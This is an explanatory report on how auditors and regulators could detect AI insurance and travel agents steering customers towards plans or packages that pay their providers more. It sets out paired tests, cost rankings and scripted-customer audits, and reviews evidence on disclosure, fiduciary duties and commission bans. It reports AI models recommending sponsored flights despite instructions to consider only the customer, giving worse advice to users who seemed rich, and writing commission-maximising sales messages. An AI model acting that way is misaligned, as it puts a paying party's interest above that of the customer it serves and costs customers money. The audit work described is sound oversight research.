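However, a calculation can expose bad insurance advice, though not a bad book recommendation. Of the two employer plans in the section on people's mistakes, the one with the $500 deductible always costs the customer at least $200 a year more. An agent that has to show total costs can't make that plan look good with accurate numbers. A rule to minimise expected total cost, with an allowance for risk, could do for insurance what "pick the cheapest" did for flights. Bias could still enter through the assumptions, such as how often the customer will need care.

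Most employees in *Choose to Lose* picked dominated plans when their own money was at stake. Even if people are more careful with a policy costing thousands of dollars than with a free e-book, that care may not protect them much.

The tests on newer models don't settle whether they favour whoever pays. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Sol did fairly well on related tasks, but none of these studies repeated the flight test on them or gave them a real insurance menu. Researchers could do both at little expense by offering an agent a menu that includes a dominated plan and naming that plan's insurer as the sponsor. If the agent recommended that plan to a customer with plenty of savings, the only explanation other than favouring the sponsor would be an arithmetic mistake, and running the same menu without a sponsor would check for that.

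## How could hidden steering be detected?

A customer who asks an AI agent for a health plan usually gets one recommendation and a sensible explanation. She doesn't see every plan the agent rejected, or what it would have recommended if every plan paid its provider the same amount. She may never find out that her plan is too expensive, and she may discover that it covers too little only when she makes a claim years later.

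To detect steering, an auditor needs many recommendations and some way to work out what the agent would have recommended if no payment had been involved. A consumer won't learn much by comparing her recommendation with a friend's, because they have different needs and agents often answer the same question differently each time. Even if she finds a cheaper plan, the agent may have made a mistake.

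### Three kinds of audit

In a paired test, the auditor runs the agent twice on the same customer, with the same plans, prices and wording, and changes only what insurers pay the agent's provider. In one run, every insurer pays the same amount. In the other, one insurer pays more. The auditor repeats this with many customers and counts how often the recommendation moves towards the higher-paying insurer's plan and how often it moves away.

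In the flight experiments, models responded strongly to a suggestion that they favour sponsors but much less to the size of the commission. An auditor who doubled the commission but left in an instruction to favour "partners" might therefore miss the steering. The auditor would do better to remove the instruction or make a different insurer the partner. Either change requires control over the operator instructions, so the provider has to cooperate or a regulator has to compel it to.

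In a cost ranking, the auditor calculates what every plan would cost each customer across good and bad years, as Picwell does, with an allowance for risk. The customer's loss is the cost of the recommended plan minus the cost of the best one, and the auditor reports the average loss in dollars. This requires logs of what real customers told the agent and what it recommended, or just the agent's answers if the customers are invented. The auditor also needs commission schedules to check whether losses are larger when the recommended plan pays a higher commission.

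Ranking plans by cost can reveal that an agent chooses from a restricted panel, but only if the ranking includes plans from outside the panel. An agent that honestly picks the best of eight poor plans will look fine when compared with those eight, even if its pick costs much more than the cheapest plan on the whole market.

The third method is to send scripted customers to the live product, as researchers did with insurance agents in India. The auditor sets each customer's age, doctors, medicines and savings, and works out beforehand which plans would suit them. Testers then open new accounts, follow the scripts, save what appears on screen and repeat the test on different days. They stop before applying, because an application needs truthful answers from a real person.

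Scripted customers encounter the same instructions, tools and ads as real customers, including ones the auditor doesn't know about. The auditor can't switch the commission off, so the closest substitute is a real change in a plan's commission. If an insurer stopped paying commission on one plan in November but left its price and cover alone, the auditor could run the same scripts before and after the change. A fall in recommendations for that plan, but not for similar ones, would be good evidence of steering.

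| Method | Access the auditor needs | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Paired test | Control over operator instructions and tool data | Missing insurers, quotes that a tool drops before the agent sees them, preferences from training |
| Cost ranking | Logs or test answers, plan terms, and commission schedules to link losses to pay | The reason for a bad recommendation, and anything the cost formula leaves out |
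| Scripted customers | None from the provider | The reason for a bad recommendation, and treatment that depends on a long account history |

Biases a model learned in training are hard to find because they remain when the auditor deletes the commercial instruction. One check is to swap the insurers' names between two plans and see whether the recommendation follows the name. If it does, the model favors that insurer, although this may reflect a reputation the insurer has earned.

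### A worked example

Suppose an auditor runs a paired test with 1,000 customer profiles and two health plans, A and B. (All the figures are invented.) In the first run, both plans pay the AI agent's provider $180 a year. In the second, plan A pays $270 and the operator instructions name its insurer as a partner.

| | Recommends A when A pays more | Recommends B when A pays more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
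| Recommends A when both pay the same | 310 | 20 | 330 |
| Recommends B when both pay the same | 80 | 590 | 670 |
| Total | 390 | 610 | 1,000 |

The recommendation stayed the same for 900 customers, moved towards the higher-paying plan for 80 and moved away from it for 20. The auditor subtracts the 20 from the 80 because the 20 probably reflect random variation in the agent's answers, and a similar number probably moved towards the higher-paying plan by chance. The net steering rate is (80 − 20) ÷ 1,000, or 6%.

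A McNemar test checks whether chance could explain the whole difference. It leaves out the 900 customers whose recommendation stayed the same and uses only the 100 whose recommendation changed. If the commercial tie had no effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as lopsided as 80 to 20 would occur about once in 900 million tries. A split of 60 to 40 would be much weaker evidence, because chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided almost 6% of the time.

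The McNemar test doesn't measure harm, and with enough profiles it would detect even a trivial bias. So the auditor also calculates how much each change costs the customer. Suppose the 80 customers who moved to plan A would pay an average of $500 a year more there, and the 20 who moved to plan B would save an average of $200. The net loss is $40,000 − $4,000 = $36,000. That averages $36 for each customer in the audit, but it falls mostly on the roughly 60 customers whom the agent steered, who lose about $600 each. If everyone bought the recommended plan, the provider would earn about $5,400 from steering those 60, so customers would lose almost $7 for every dollar the provider gained.

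Ranking the same answers by cost might show that recommended plans cost an average of $110 more than the best one when both plans paid the same commission, and $146 more when plan A paid a higher one. The $110 would be due to poor ability and the additional $36 to disloyalty. An auditor who saw only the second run might wrongly blame the whole $146 on the commission.

### A trial run with simulated travellers

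*TourMart* (Yao Liu, 2026) audits AI travel agents in broadly this way. A small language model, told to act as a booking site's sales assistant and maximise the site's commission, wrote a message recommending a hotel and flight package. Liu compared this message with a bare template that gave the package, price, commission rate and extras. Another model played the traveller and scored each message from −1 to 1 on how well the trip seemed to fit, how trustworthy the message was, how risky the trip seemed and how urgent the decision felt.

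A formula turned those scores into an adjustment to the package's value:

adjustment = budget × (0.03 × fit + 0.015 × trust − 0.025 × risk + 0.01 × urgency)

The simulated traveller accepted a package if its value minus its price, plus this adjustment, reached a set threshold. For a traveller with a $2,000 budget, a message that raised the fit score by 0.5 would add $30. This would change the decision only if the package was already within $30 of the threshold, so Liu tested only packages near it.

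With one model as the traveller, 12 of 143 decisions changed from no to yes under the sales message and one changed from yes to no, a net effect of 7.69 percentage points. A split that lopsided would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time. With a different model as the traveller, five decisions changed to yes and none to no, an effect of 3.50 points. This result is not significant at the usual 5% level, because five changes would all go the same way by chance about 6% of the time. In a later run with 270 pairs, the split was eight to none, which is statistically significant.

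These results show that the method can detect an effect, but they don't isolate the effect of the commission. The two messages in each pair differed in their instructions, their sales language and whether they gave the commission rate. Liu's simulator could also write messages with instructions to maximise the traveller's welfare, and comparing those with the commission messages would have been a cleaner test. Both messages in a pair recommended the same package, so the experiment couldn't detect the more obvious kind of steering, in which the agent picks a different product.

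Liu's quality check allowed at most 20% of the sales messages to be refusals or evasive answers, but by its count 55.9% were. Stricter matching of the same data also changes the size of the effect and gives 409 pairs.

Liu suggests that a company could report the main finding as 7.7 extra steered recommendations per 100 sessions. That would be misleading, because the change was in whether travellers accepted a recommendation, and the sample left out travellers whose decision a message couldn't easily change. We also don't know how closely the simulated travellers resemble real ones. An insurance audit could avoid some of these problems by recording which plan the agent recommends and calculating its cost, without simulating the customer's reaction.

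### Testing the product people actually use

Auditors often use software to query a model directly through a developer interface (API). This is cheaper than operating a website and gives them more control. But the consumer product may use a different model, search system or set of instructions.

*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely chatbots' API answers match the answers on their websites. The researchers sent each of 117 real requests for advice on buying phones and other physical goods three times to ChatGPT's website, Gemini's website, OpenAI's and Google's APIs, and Google Search, which sometimes shows AI-written answers called AI Overviews. They sent each API request less than a third of a second after capturing the website's answer, so a change in the news or in prices is unlikely to explain the differences.

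The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of items two answers shared by the number of distinct items across both. If two answers each cite three websites and have one in common, the overlap is one in five, or 20%. The average overlap between websites cited by the consumer product and by the API was 12.0% for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. In 60.9% of the ChatGPT pairs, there was no overlap.

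Some of that mismatch is ordinary variation. When the researchers repeated a question on the same website, the cited sources overlapped by only 26.0% on ChatGPT and 29.8% on Gemini. The overlap between API and website answers was still clearly lower. ChatGPT's API also cited manufacturers more often, while its website cited more technology publications, which could plausibly lead to different advice. But the researchers compared only the sources, not the recommended products, so they haven't shown that a shopper would get different recommendations.

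Their results are still a good reason not to certify an insurance agent from API tests alone. An auditor could use the API to explore how a model responds to a commission, then send scripted customers to the live product to check for the same pattern. The API can also show more of how the agent reached its answer. ChatGPT's API showed that search found an average of about 37 pages per answer, of which about three were cited. In an insurance audit, similar records could show which quotes the agent received and left out.

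The recommended products also changed a lot between identical requests. The average overlap between two ChatGPT answers was 17.8%, compared with 28.7% for Gemini and 42.1% for AI Overviews. The true figures are somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

This kind of variation makes steering harder to detect. Suppose the insurance agent in the worked example had changed its recommendation for 400 customers, 230 towards plan A and 170 away from it. The net steering rate would still be 6%, but a split that uneven would occur by chance about three times in 1,000, instead of once in 900 million. Answers should vary less for a choice between two plans than for an open question about every phone on sale. An auditor can still measure this variation by running some profiles twice with no changes, and can test each profile several times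 under each condition.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did not test for commercial influence. They also used logged-out sessions with no chat history, whereas an insurance customer may have told ChatGPT about their income and illnesses over several months. Since models in the flight experiments gave worse advice to users who seemed rich, an insurance audit should include accounts with a chat history. It should also record the agent's wording, not just the product names. ChatGPT stated a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended a product, while Gemini did so in 7%.

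### What EU law will let auditors see

At the end of August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which put it in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. It was the first AI chatbot to be designated this way, according to Hajdari (2026) in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. The designation applies to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*.

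OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. The duties include assessing the risks its service creates, undergoing independent audits every year and publishing a repository of its ads, as Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) explains in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*. The repository could help with an insurance audit. If it shows that an insurer started advertising in March, auditors could check whether ChatGPT began recommending that insurer more often, though they would need scripted conversations from before March to compare.

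Regulators have the strongest powers to detect hidden steering. Article 40 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman in *Art. 40 DSA*, lets the Commission or the Irish regulator demand the data they need to check compliance. They can also make OpenAI explain "the design, the logic, the functioning and the testing" of its algorithms. *DSA Recital 96*, in the Act's preamble, mentions data on how companies test their recommendation and advertising systems. So a regulator might be able to see how OpenAI checks its promise that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers.

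Academics can apply for internal data as "vetted researchers". They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. Their project must also concern a "systemic risk". The official list of these risks includes harm to consumer protection, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), so a study of steering could qualify. OpenAI could object that a request would expose trade secrets, but it would have to propose another way to provide suitable data.

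Researchers outside universities, such as those at consumer groups, have a right to data that anyone can see on the service. This probably won't help them much in detecting steering, because customers' conversations with ChatGPT aren't public.

Access to internal data has been slow. Applications opened in October 2025, and by 20 May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests without obtaining any data, according to Brandstätter (2026) in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*. In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026), one team describes waiting about 80 working days for a decision on its request for TikTok data, which the Irish regulator rejected on five of seven conditions, including proof of the team's independence from commercial interests. The closest precedent for ChatGPT may be a request about Google's AI Overviews, described in AlgorithmWatch's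 *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* That request concerns lost traffic to news sites but involves the same kind of product.

The designation may also not cover much of what an insurance auditor wants to see. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web, and Vermeulen and Lemoine say it is unsettled how far the duties extend to ordinary chat. Insurify and other companies with apps in ChatGPT hold their own commission schedules, which the designation doesn't require them to share. A specialist insurance agent with two million users would be far below the threshold for designation.

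### When the plan that pays more may be better

An insurer that pays high commissions may also provide better service. Suppose plan A costs the customer $200 a year more than plan B and pays the agent's provider $90 more. Plan A's insurer settles claims in a week, while plan B's takes a month. If the agent recommends plan A to most people, ranking the plans by cost will show each of them losing $200 a year. The provider can reply that faster claims are worth the extra money, which is true for some customers.

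Sales figures can't show whether an agent is steering people. Liu points out that a travel site's bookings rise in the same way whether it finds people a better match or pushes them towards a worse one that pays the site more.

A paired test can help show whether an agent recommends plan A for its commission or for its insurer's faster claims service. First, the auditor sets the same commission for both plans and leaves the claim times unchanged. If the agent still recommends plan A as often, the commission wasn't the reason. Next, the auditor swaps the claim times. If the agent still recommends plan A when its insurer is the slower one, service wasn't the reason either, even if the agent says it was.

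Auditors who can only use the live product should test the agent with plans from the same insurer, because the service is usually the same. For example, the two employer plans in the section on people's mistakes differed only in premium and deductible. At a 5% commission, the plan with the $500 deductible would pay $150 a year and the plan with the $1,000 deductible would pay $120. Quicker claims can't justify recommending the $500-deductible plan, which costs the customer more however much care she needs. Repeated recommendations of that plan could still come from a mistake about deductibles, so the auditor should check whether the agent also recommends the more expensive plan when it doesn't pay a higher commission.

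When the plans come from different insurers, an auditor can report a break-even value instead of counting the whole $200 as a loss. In the example, the recommendation makes sense only for customers who would pay at least $200 a year for quicker claims. No single figure is correct for everyone. In the Californian trial, adding a score to the website seemed to change how much people valued quality.

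Steering is hardest to detect when a provider chooses its standard of quality with commissions in mind. Suppose a provider could rank insurers by claim speed, complaints or financial strength, and tells its agent to give claim speed the most weight because the insurers that pay the highest commissions do well on it. A paired test would find no steering, because commissions influenced the people who wrote the rule but play no part in how the agent applies it. Auditors could test how much the ranking changes under other reasonable weights, but they would probably need the provider's internal records to show why it chose these.

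## Which rules have reduced steering by human advisers?

Regulators have tried to reduce steering by making advisers disclose their pay, giving them a legal duty to the customer, and changing how they are paid. Disclosure is the most common of these remedies and has the worst record. Legal duties and pay rules seem to have improved what customers buy, though they may also have left some customers without access to advice.

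Most of the measurements come from mortgages, investments and annuities (insurance products that people use to save for retirement and draw an income). They apply to health or car insurance only by analogy.

### Disclosing the payment

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies partly on disclosure. A customer who knows that a broker earns more from one plan can give less weight to the broker's recommendation of it. But disclosure helps only if customers allow enough for the conflict and brokers don't respond by pushing harder.

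In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) used jars of coins to test the effects of disclosing advisers' conflicts of interest. One participant saw a jar briefly from a distance, guessed how much money it held, and earned more for a closer guess. An adviser who could examine the jar properly suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. When advisers were paid for high guesses, the researchers told some guessers about this conflict but not others.

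| What the adviser earned money for | Adviser's average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16 | $14 |
| A high guess, conflict not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| A high guess, conflict disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Disclosing the conflict raised the advisers' suggestions by about $4. Guessers who knew about the conflict guessed $6 below the suggestion, instead of $3 below. This wasn't enough to offset the increase, so they guessed higher than people who didn't know about the conflict.

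Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser who expects customers to discount the advice can exaggerate to make up for it. Advisers may also feel morally licensed to exaggerate because they think a customer who has been warned is responsible for the outcome. The same researchers tested both explanations in later experiments (*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011).

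In the inequality from the section on brokers, L is the cost to the broker of a bad match, including a guilty conscience. Suppose disclosure eased a broker's conscience enough to cut L from $200 to $100. With a $90 gap in commission, the broker would then recommend the higher-paying plan whenever it had at least a 5% chance of being the better one, compared with 27.5% before disclosure.

*The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports six experiments in which disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest could make people trust the advice less but also feel more pressure to follow it. Refusing can feel unkind when a customer knows that the adviser will lose money as a result. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, when people could decide in private, and when they could change their minds later.

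### When customers mistake a commission for a cost

Even an honest adviser's disclosure can mislead customers. In 2002, the US housing department proposed that mortgage brokers disclose what lenders paid them. Lenders paid brokers extra for loans with above-market interest rates, and the department worried that brokers were keeping this money instead of using it to reduce borrowers' upfront costs. The proposal would not have required a similar disclosure from lenders that sold directly to borrowers, even if they earned the same amount from an identical loan.

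Lacko and Pappalardo (2004), two economists at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), tested disclosures of broker pay on just over 500 recent mortgage customers in *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition*. They randomly divided the customers into five groups of 103 or 104 and asked everyone to compare the costs of two invented loans. Three groups also saw the lender's payment to the broker, each with different wording or layout, and two control groups didn't. Each person did the task twice, once when the broker's loan was cheaper and once when the two loans cost the same.

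| What customers saw | Identified the cheaper loan | Chose the cheaper loan | Recognised equal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No broker payment (two control groups) | About 90% | 85% and 94% | 95% and 99% |
| Housing department's original version | 71% | 65% | 49% |
| Revised version | 72% | 70% | 53% |
| Revised version with FTC wording | 63% | 60% | 57% |

At most 3% of the control groups chose the more expensive loan, compared with 16% to 27% of those who saw the payment disclosure. When the loans cost the same, about 60% of the people who saw the disclosure picked one anyway, and roughly 75% to 90% of those picked the direct lender's. They apparently treated the payment as an extra charge, although it came from the lender. Moving the disclosure to a second page didn't solve the problem.

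Lacko and Pappalardo used simplified forms, which made people more likely to notice the disclosure than they would be in a real stack of mortgage papers. The results therefore apply to customers who read the disclosure. This is a problem for supporters of disclosure, because it can only work as intended if customers read it.

### When disclosure helps

Disclosing the cost of the product works better than disclosing the adviser's pay. For *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*, Lacko and Pappalardo (2007) interviewed 36 recent mortgage customers and tested existing and prototype forms on more than 800. The FTC concluded that better forms could significantly help people recognise what a loan costs. These forms gave customers information about the loan they were choosing, so they didn't have to guess how much a conflict of interest had distorted the advice.

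A comparison with unbiased advice can help for the same reason. It shows the customer how large the bias is. In the last of their 2011 experiments, Cain and colleagues found that people discounted biased advice more adequately when they saw it next to unbiased advice.

Disclosure may also reduce steering by leading advisers to turn down the payment, if they can. In experiments that gave advisers this choice, many preferred to avoid the conflict and have nothing to disclose. A broker paid entirely by commission doesn't really have that choice.

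Some of the encouraging laboratory results may not carry over to real life. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Real brokers often believe their own advice, and customers can tell. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect, and concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition is less reassuring in insurance, where customers seldom find out whether the advice was good, so brokers' reputations can't reflect its quality.

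Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that a blogger's disclosure could make the blog more persuasive by increasing readers' trust in the blogger's expertise. The effect shrank when readers stopped to think about what the disclosure meant.

Some of these problems should be smaller with AI agents. Nothing suggests that a language model exaggerates because it has eased its conscience. People shopping with software can usually decide in private and come back later, both of which reduced the pressure to comply. They may also care less about a company's commission than about the livelihood of an adviser sitting in front of them, although nobody in these experiments was dealing with software.

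The other problems would remain, because they come from the customer or the form. In the e-book experiment, more than half of the people who saw "Sponsored" labels still chose a sponsored book. A provider could also instruct its agent to be more persuasive whenever a label appears, which would reproduce strategic exaggeration even if no adviser had a motive of its own.

Commission disclosure rules that cover only some sellers could lead customers to choose more expensive offers, as with mortgages. Suppose an AI agent offers a car policy for $1,200 and discloses a $120 commission, while an insurer's own app offers the same cover for $1,250 and discloses nothing. Some customers would probably choose the insurer's app and pay $50 more. In India, where disclosure rules covered only some products, sellers switched to policies whose commissions they didn't have to disclose.

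Software makes a more useful disclosure possible. A provider could rerun the ranking as if every insurer paid it the same, then show the customer any plan that moved up and how much cheaper it was. This would give her the unbiased comparison that helped in the 2011 experiment. A human broker can't credibly say what he would have recommended if his pay had been different.

### Duties and annuity sales

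A fiduciary duty requires an adviser to make a proper effort for the client and put the client's interests ahead of the adviser's own. An adviser who breaches this duty may have to compensate the client for losses. US sellers of investments have often faced a weaker standard, which requires only that a product be suitable for the client. If two products are suitable, the seller can recommend the one that pays the seller more.

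The difference matters for variable annuities, which let customers invest savings through an insurer in funds they choose and later draw an income. *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) found that insurers typically paid brokers higher commissions for selling more expensive annuities, and that sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'.

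Egan and colleagues studied the response to a 2016 US Labor Department rule that would have made these brokers fiduciaries. After the department proposed it, sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52%. Brokers may simply have sold fewer annuities of all kinds because they feared lawsuits. Suppose they had been selling 100 low-expense annuities and 100 high-expense ones. If sales of both fell to 48, customers would be getting less advice, and the annuities they bought would be no better. If only sales of the high-expense ones fell to 48, their share of sales would drop from 50% to 32%.

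The mix of annuities sold appears to have changed, because sales became more sensitive to expenses. Insurers also made relatively more low-expense annuities available, so the improvement didn't come only from brokers' advice. Egan and colleagues estimate that investors were better off overall.

A federal appeals court struck down the rule in 2018, which means much of the response came from companies preparing for it. A comparison over time could also reflect other changes in those years.

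*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2019) avoids that problem by comparing US states where courts have imposed a fiduciary duty on people licensed only as broker-dealers (sellers of investments) with states where they haven't. It uses data on 22,472 annuity contracts from one large company, sold between 2013 and 2015 in counties along the borders between the two groups of states.

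Neighbouring counties can still differ, so the researchers used a second group of advisers as a control. These advisers were also registered as investment advisers, and federal law made them fiduciaries in every state. The calculation is:

effect of the duty = (difference across the border for broker-dealers) − (difference across the border for advisers who are fiduciaries everywhere)

Where a state duty applied, broker-dealers sold annuities with risk-adjusted returns 0.20 percentage points a year higher than across the border. The control group's returns were 0.06 points lower where the duty applied. Subtracting the control group's difference gives an effect of about 0.25 points, allowing for rounding, compared with an average return of 2.8%. Broker-dealers' clients invested an average of $119,400, so the improvement was worth about $300 in the first year.

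Broker-dealers with a fiduciary duty sold fewer variable annuities and more of a simpler type of annuity that protects customers from market losses. The variable annuities they did sell had more and better-rated funds to choose from. Customers probably didn't cause the difference by seeking out fiduciaries, because surveys show that most can't tell which kind of adviser they have.

### Did the advice improve, or did bad firms leave?

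The duty also reduced the number of broker-dealer firms by about 16%, with local firms affected most. The total number of firms fell by about 9%, although that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change. The average could therefore have improved because the mix of firms changed, even if no adviser gave better advice.

Suppose three firms sell annuities that return 1%, 2.5% and 3.5%. If the duty brings legal bills that only the 1% firm can't afford, that firm closes and the average return rises from 2.3% to 3%. But the other two firms recommend the same annuities as before, and nobody starts selling one that returns more than 3.5%. If the duty instead makes bad advice more expensive to give, the 1% firm may stay open and recommend a better annuity. Some of its competitors may close, which could leave room for a new firm selling annuities that return 4%.

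Bhattacharya and colleagues therefore checked whether firms began to offer better advice than had been available without the duty, and found evidence that they did. Their model suggests that the duty both raised the general cost of complying and made bad advice more expensive to give. The general cost caused most of the closures but didn't much change the mix of good and bad firms. When only bad advice became more expensive, firms usually found it more profitable to change their advice than to close.

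In simulations, advice kept improving as duties became stricter, and the published version of the paper repeats this result (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025). Even the least favourable kind of stricter duty, which raised only the general cost of doing business, did better than keeping out firms known for bad advice, which doesn't change how the remaining firms behave.

The rule also left buyers with fewer firms to choose from. Having fewer firms nearby didn't noticeably change the advice the remaining firms gave. But the data cover only people who bought an annuity, so they don't show whether anyone went without advice because a local firm had closed.

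### What a duty would change for software

These duties work because clients can complain, go to arbitration or sue, even if they didn't know about the duties when they bought. An AI agent has no savings or career to lose, so clients must be able to take these steps against its provider. Copying the duties into the agent's instructions isn't enough. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended sponsored flights despite instructions to consider only the customer.

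In one respect, a provider is easier to hold liable than a brokerage, because a provider's instruction affects every user and stays in its records, while a broker steers customers one at a time and each has to prove her own case. In the previous section's invented audit, steering cost 1,000 customers a net $36,000 and earned the provider $5,400. With a million customers, the losses would be $36 million and the provider's earnings $5.4 million. If the only penalty were to repay the customers' losses, steering would stop being profitable once the chance of being caught passed 15%.

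That chance could easily be lower if nobody audits the agent. Many customers lose too little to sue individually, so private complaints alone may not deter providers much. Insurers could also weaken the duty's effect by paying providers more to take the risk, as they do in Honda, Inderst and Ottaviani's model of human advisers.

Compliance costs could affect software companies differently. Lawyers, audits and record-keeping cost a provider with 100 million users very little per person, but they could force a small independent provider to close. If that provider was the only one that took no money from insurers, a rule meant to encourage loyalty to users would leave them with only agents whose providers take insurers' money.

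### Banning commission

A ban on commission removes the conflict of interest rather than relying on advisers to resist it. From 31 December 2012, UK advisers who recommended investments to the public could no longer take commission on new sales and had to agree a charge with the client. The ban didn't cover ordinary life and illness insurance, so British brokers can still earn commission on those policies.

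Europe Economics, a consultancy, reviewed the reform for the FCA in 2014 and found that advisers sold fewer of the products that had previously paid high commission and more of those that had paid little or none. Product prices had fallen by at least the amount of the old commission, but some clients appeared to be paying more for advice. The same reform also required advisers to have higher qualifications, so the ban may not explain every improvement in quality.

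It is harder to say how much the ban reduced access to advice. According to the FCA, the share of investment products sold without advice rose from around 40% in 2011–12 to about two-thirds in 2014–15. Some large banks stopped advising ordinary savers, but a few did so before the ban took effect, and buying investments online was becoming easier anyway. Fixed fees also discourage people with small savings, because a £1,000 charge is 1% of a £100,000 investment but 10% of a £10,000 one.

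The Dutch ban is more relevant to insurance. Since January 2013, Dutch advisers have been unable to take commission on products that the law treats as complex, including mortgages, life insurance and disability insurance. They can still take commission on car and home insurance. Banks and insurers that sell complex products directly must also charge separately for advice, so that advice from their sales staff doesn't appear to be free.

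The Dutch finance ministry's 2018 evaluation of the commission ban was broadly favourable. It found that advisers had less reason to push particular products, but that many people were reluctant to pay for advice and more were buying without it. Dutch sales of investment-linked life insurance had already collapsed after a scandal over hidden charges, so the ban does not explain the whole change in what people bought.

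Neither country had a comparison group like the border counties in the annuity study, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence for fiduciary duties. A ban can leave buyers worse off if it removes good advice along with bad. Buyers may choose badly without advice, and if those who stop buying are mostly cheap to insure, adverse selection will raise prices for the rest.

Software should make the loss of access less serious, because an AI provider can run another comparison at very little cost, while a human adviser has to charge for each hour spent with a client. The provider still has to persuade people to pay, so a ban would probably suit general-purpose agents better than agents that only handle insurance.

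If a ban covered only commission on completed sales, an AI provider could easily avoid it by charging insurers for clicks, advertising or access to its users. Unless insurers' apps in ChatGPT face a requirement like the Dutch one for direct sellers, a ban could also turn customers away from independent agents that charge a fee and towards those apps, which seem free but show only one company's policies.

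### Equal pay for Medicare brokers

In 2024, CMS tried to remove Medicare brokers' reward for favouring one insurer's plan over another's, while keeping their commission. It already capped commission, but insurers could also pay brokers for administrative services, such as technology, answering calls and help with licences. These payments had no fixed cap and only had to be within fair market value (Mondaq's *Texas District Court Stays Portions of CMS Rule*). CMS argued that bonuses and similar payments encouraged brokers to steer people, and that large insurers could afford them more easily (summarised in InsuranceNewsNet's *Proposed change to Medicare Advantage agents' compensation draws fire*).

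The final rule counted administrative payments as part of a broker's compensation and set them at $100 per new enrolment. This would have raised the standard first-year amount from $611 to $711 (Fierce Healthcare, *Court pauses CMS broker compensation rule for Medicare Advantage plans*). Brokers would have earned the same whichever Medicare Advantage plan a customer chose.

Suppose two insurers each pay $611 in commission, but one adds $300 for administration and the other adds $50, a gap of $250. If L is $500, a broker would recommend the higher-paying plan whenever it had at least a 25% chance of being the better one. With equal pay, the threshold would be 50%.

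A federal court in Texas blocked most of the changes to broker pay before anyone could find out whether they would work. Two industry groups sued in May 2024, and the court paused the changes on 3 July (DLA Piper, 2024). On 18 August 2025, Judge Reed O'Connor struck them down, along with restrictions on contracts between insurers and marketing firms (Becker's, *Judge rules against Medicare Advantage broker pay restrictions*). He held that CMS could regulate how insurers use compensation but couldn't set the amount. He also found that CMS hadn't responded properly to public comments or explained why it had changed its position on administrative payments (Morgan Lewis, *Medicare Advantage Agent and Broker Agreements*, 2026).

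The government didn't appeal, and Mulcahy confirms that the earlier rules remain in force until further notice. The older commission caps therefore still apply, but the fixed $100 limit on administrative payments doesn't. The judge's reasoning about prices seems to put the older caps at risk too, although CMS continues to publish them.

Policy has since moved towards looser rules. CMS's *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* (2026) removes restrictions on when and how people can talk to brokers. CMS had also proposed cutting how long companies must keep call recordings from ten years to six, which would leave less evidence for investigating old sales. In November, Bell reported in *Medicare Advantage May Remove Fixed Agent Comp Cap in 2028* (2026) that the cap on commission could also be removed. Insurers could then compete for brokers by paying more for each enrolment.

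Equal pay removes a reason for brokers to steer customers, but it doesn't make brokers better at choosing plans. Brokers at Picwell's marketplace earned the same amount for each Medicare Advantage plan, yet they chose plans poorly until they got the software. The 2024 rule also still allowed brokers to be paid differently for Medicare Advantage and Medigap.

For AI agents, equal pay would work mainly by changing the provider's incentives. A model could still follow an instruction to favour sponsors, but the provider would have much less reason to give one. It would still earn more from a sale than from advising a customer to keep her existing policy, so equal pay wouldn't prevent unnecessary switching.

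### Hiding the commission from the agent

An AI provider can hide commissions from the program that ranks plans more easily than a brokerage can hide them from its brokers, who see their own pay and talk to one another. The provider could use one program to gather information about the customer's health, doctors and savings, another to rank the plans, and a third to handle the application and collect the commission. The ranking program would receive the plans' terms and the customer's answers, but not the commission each insurer pays.

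An auditor could check that commission data is kept out of the ranking program by reading the program's instructions and recording everything it receives. Human brokers can't be checked as thoroughly, because they may privately consider their bonuses even when their employer has a good written policy. Comparing the program's rankings with and without commission figures in its input would show how much the separation matters.

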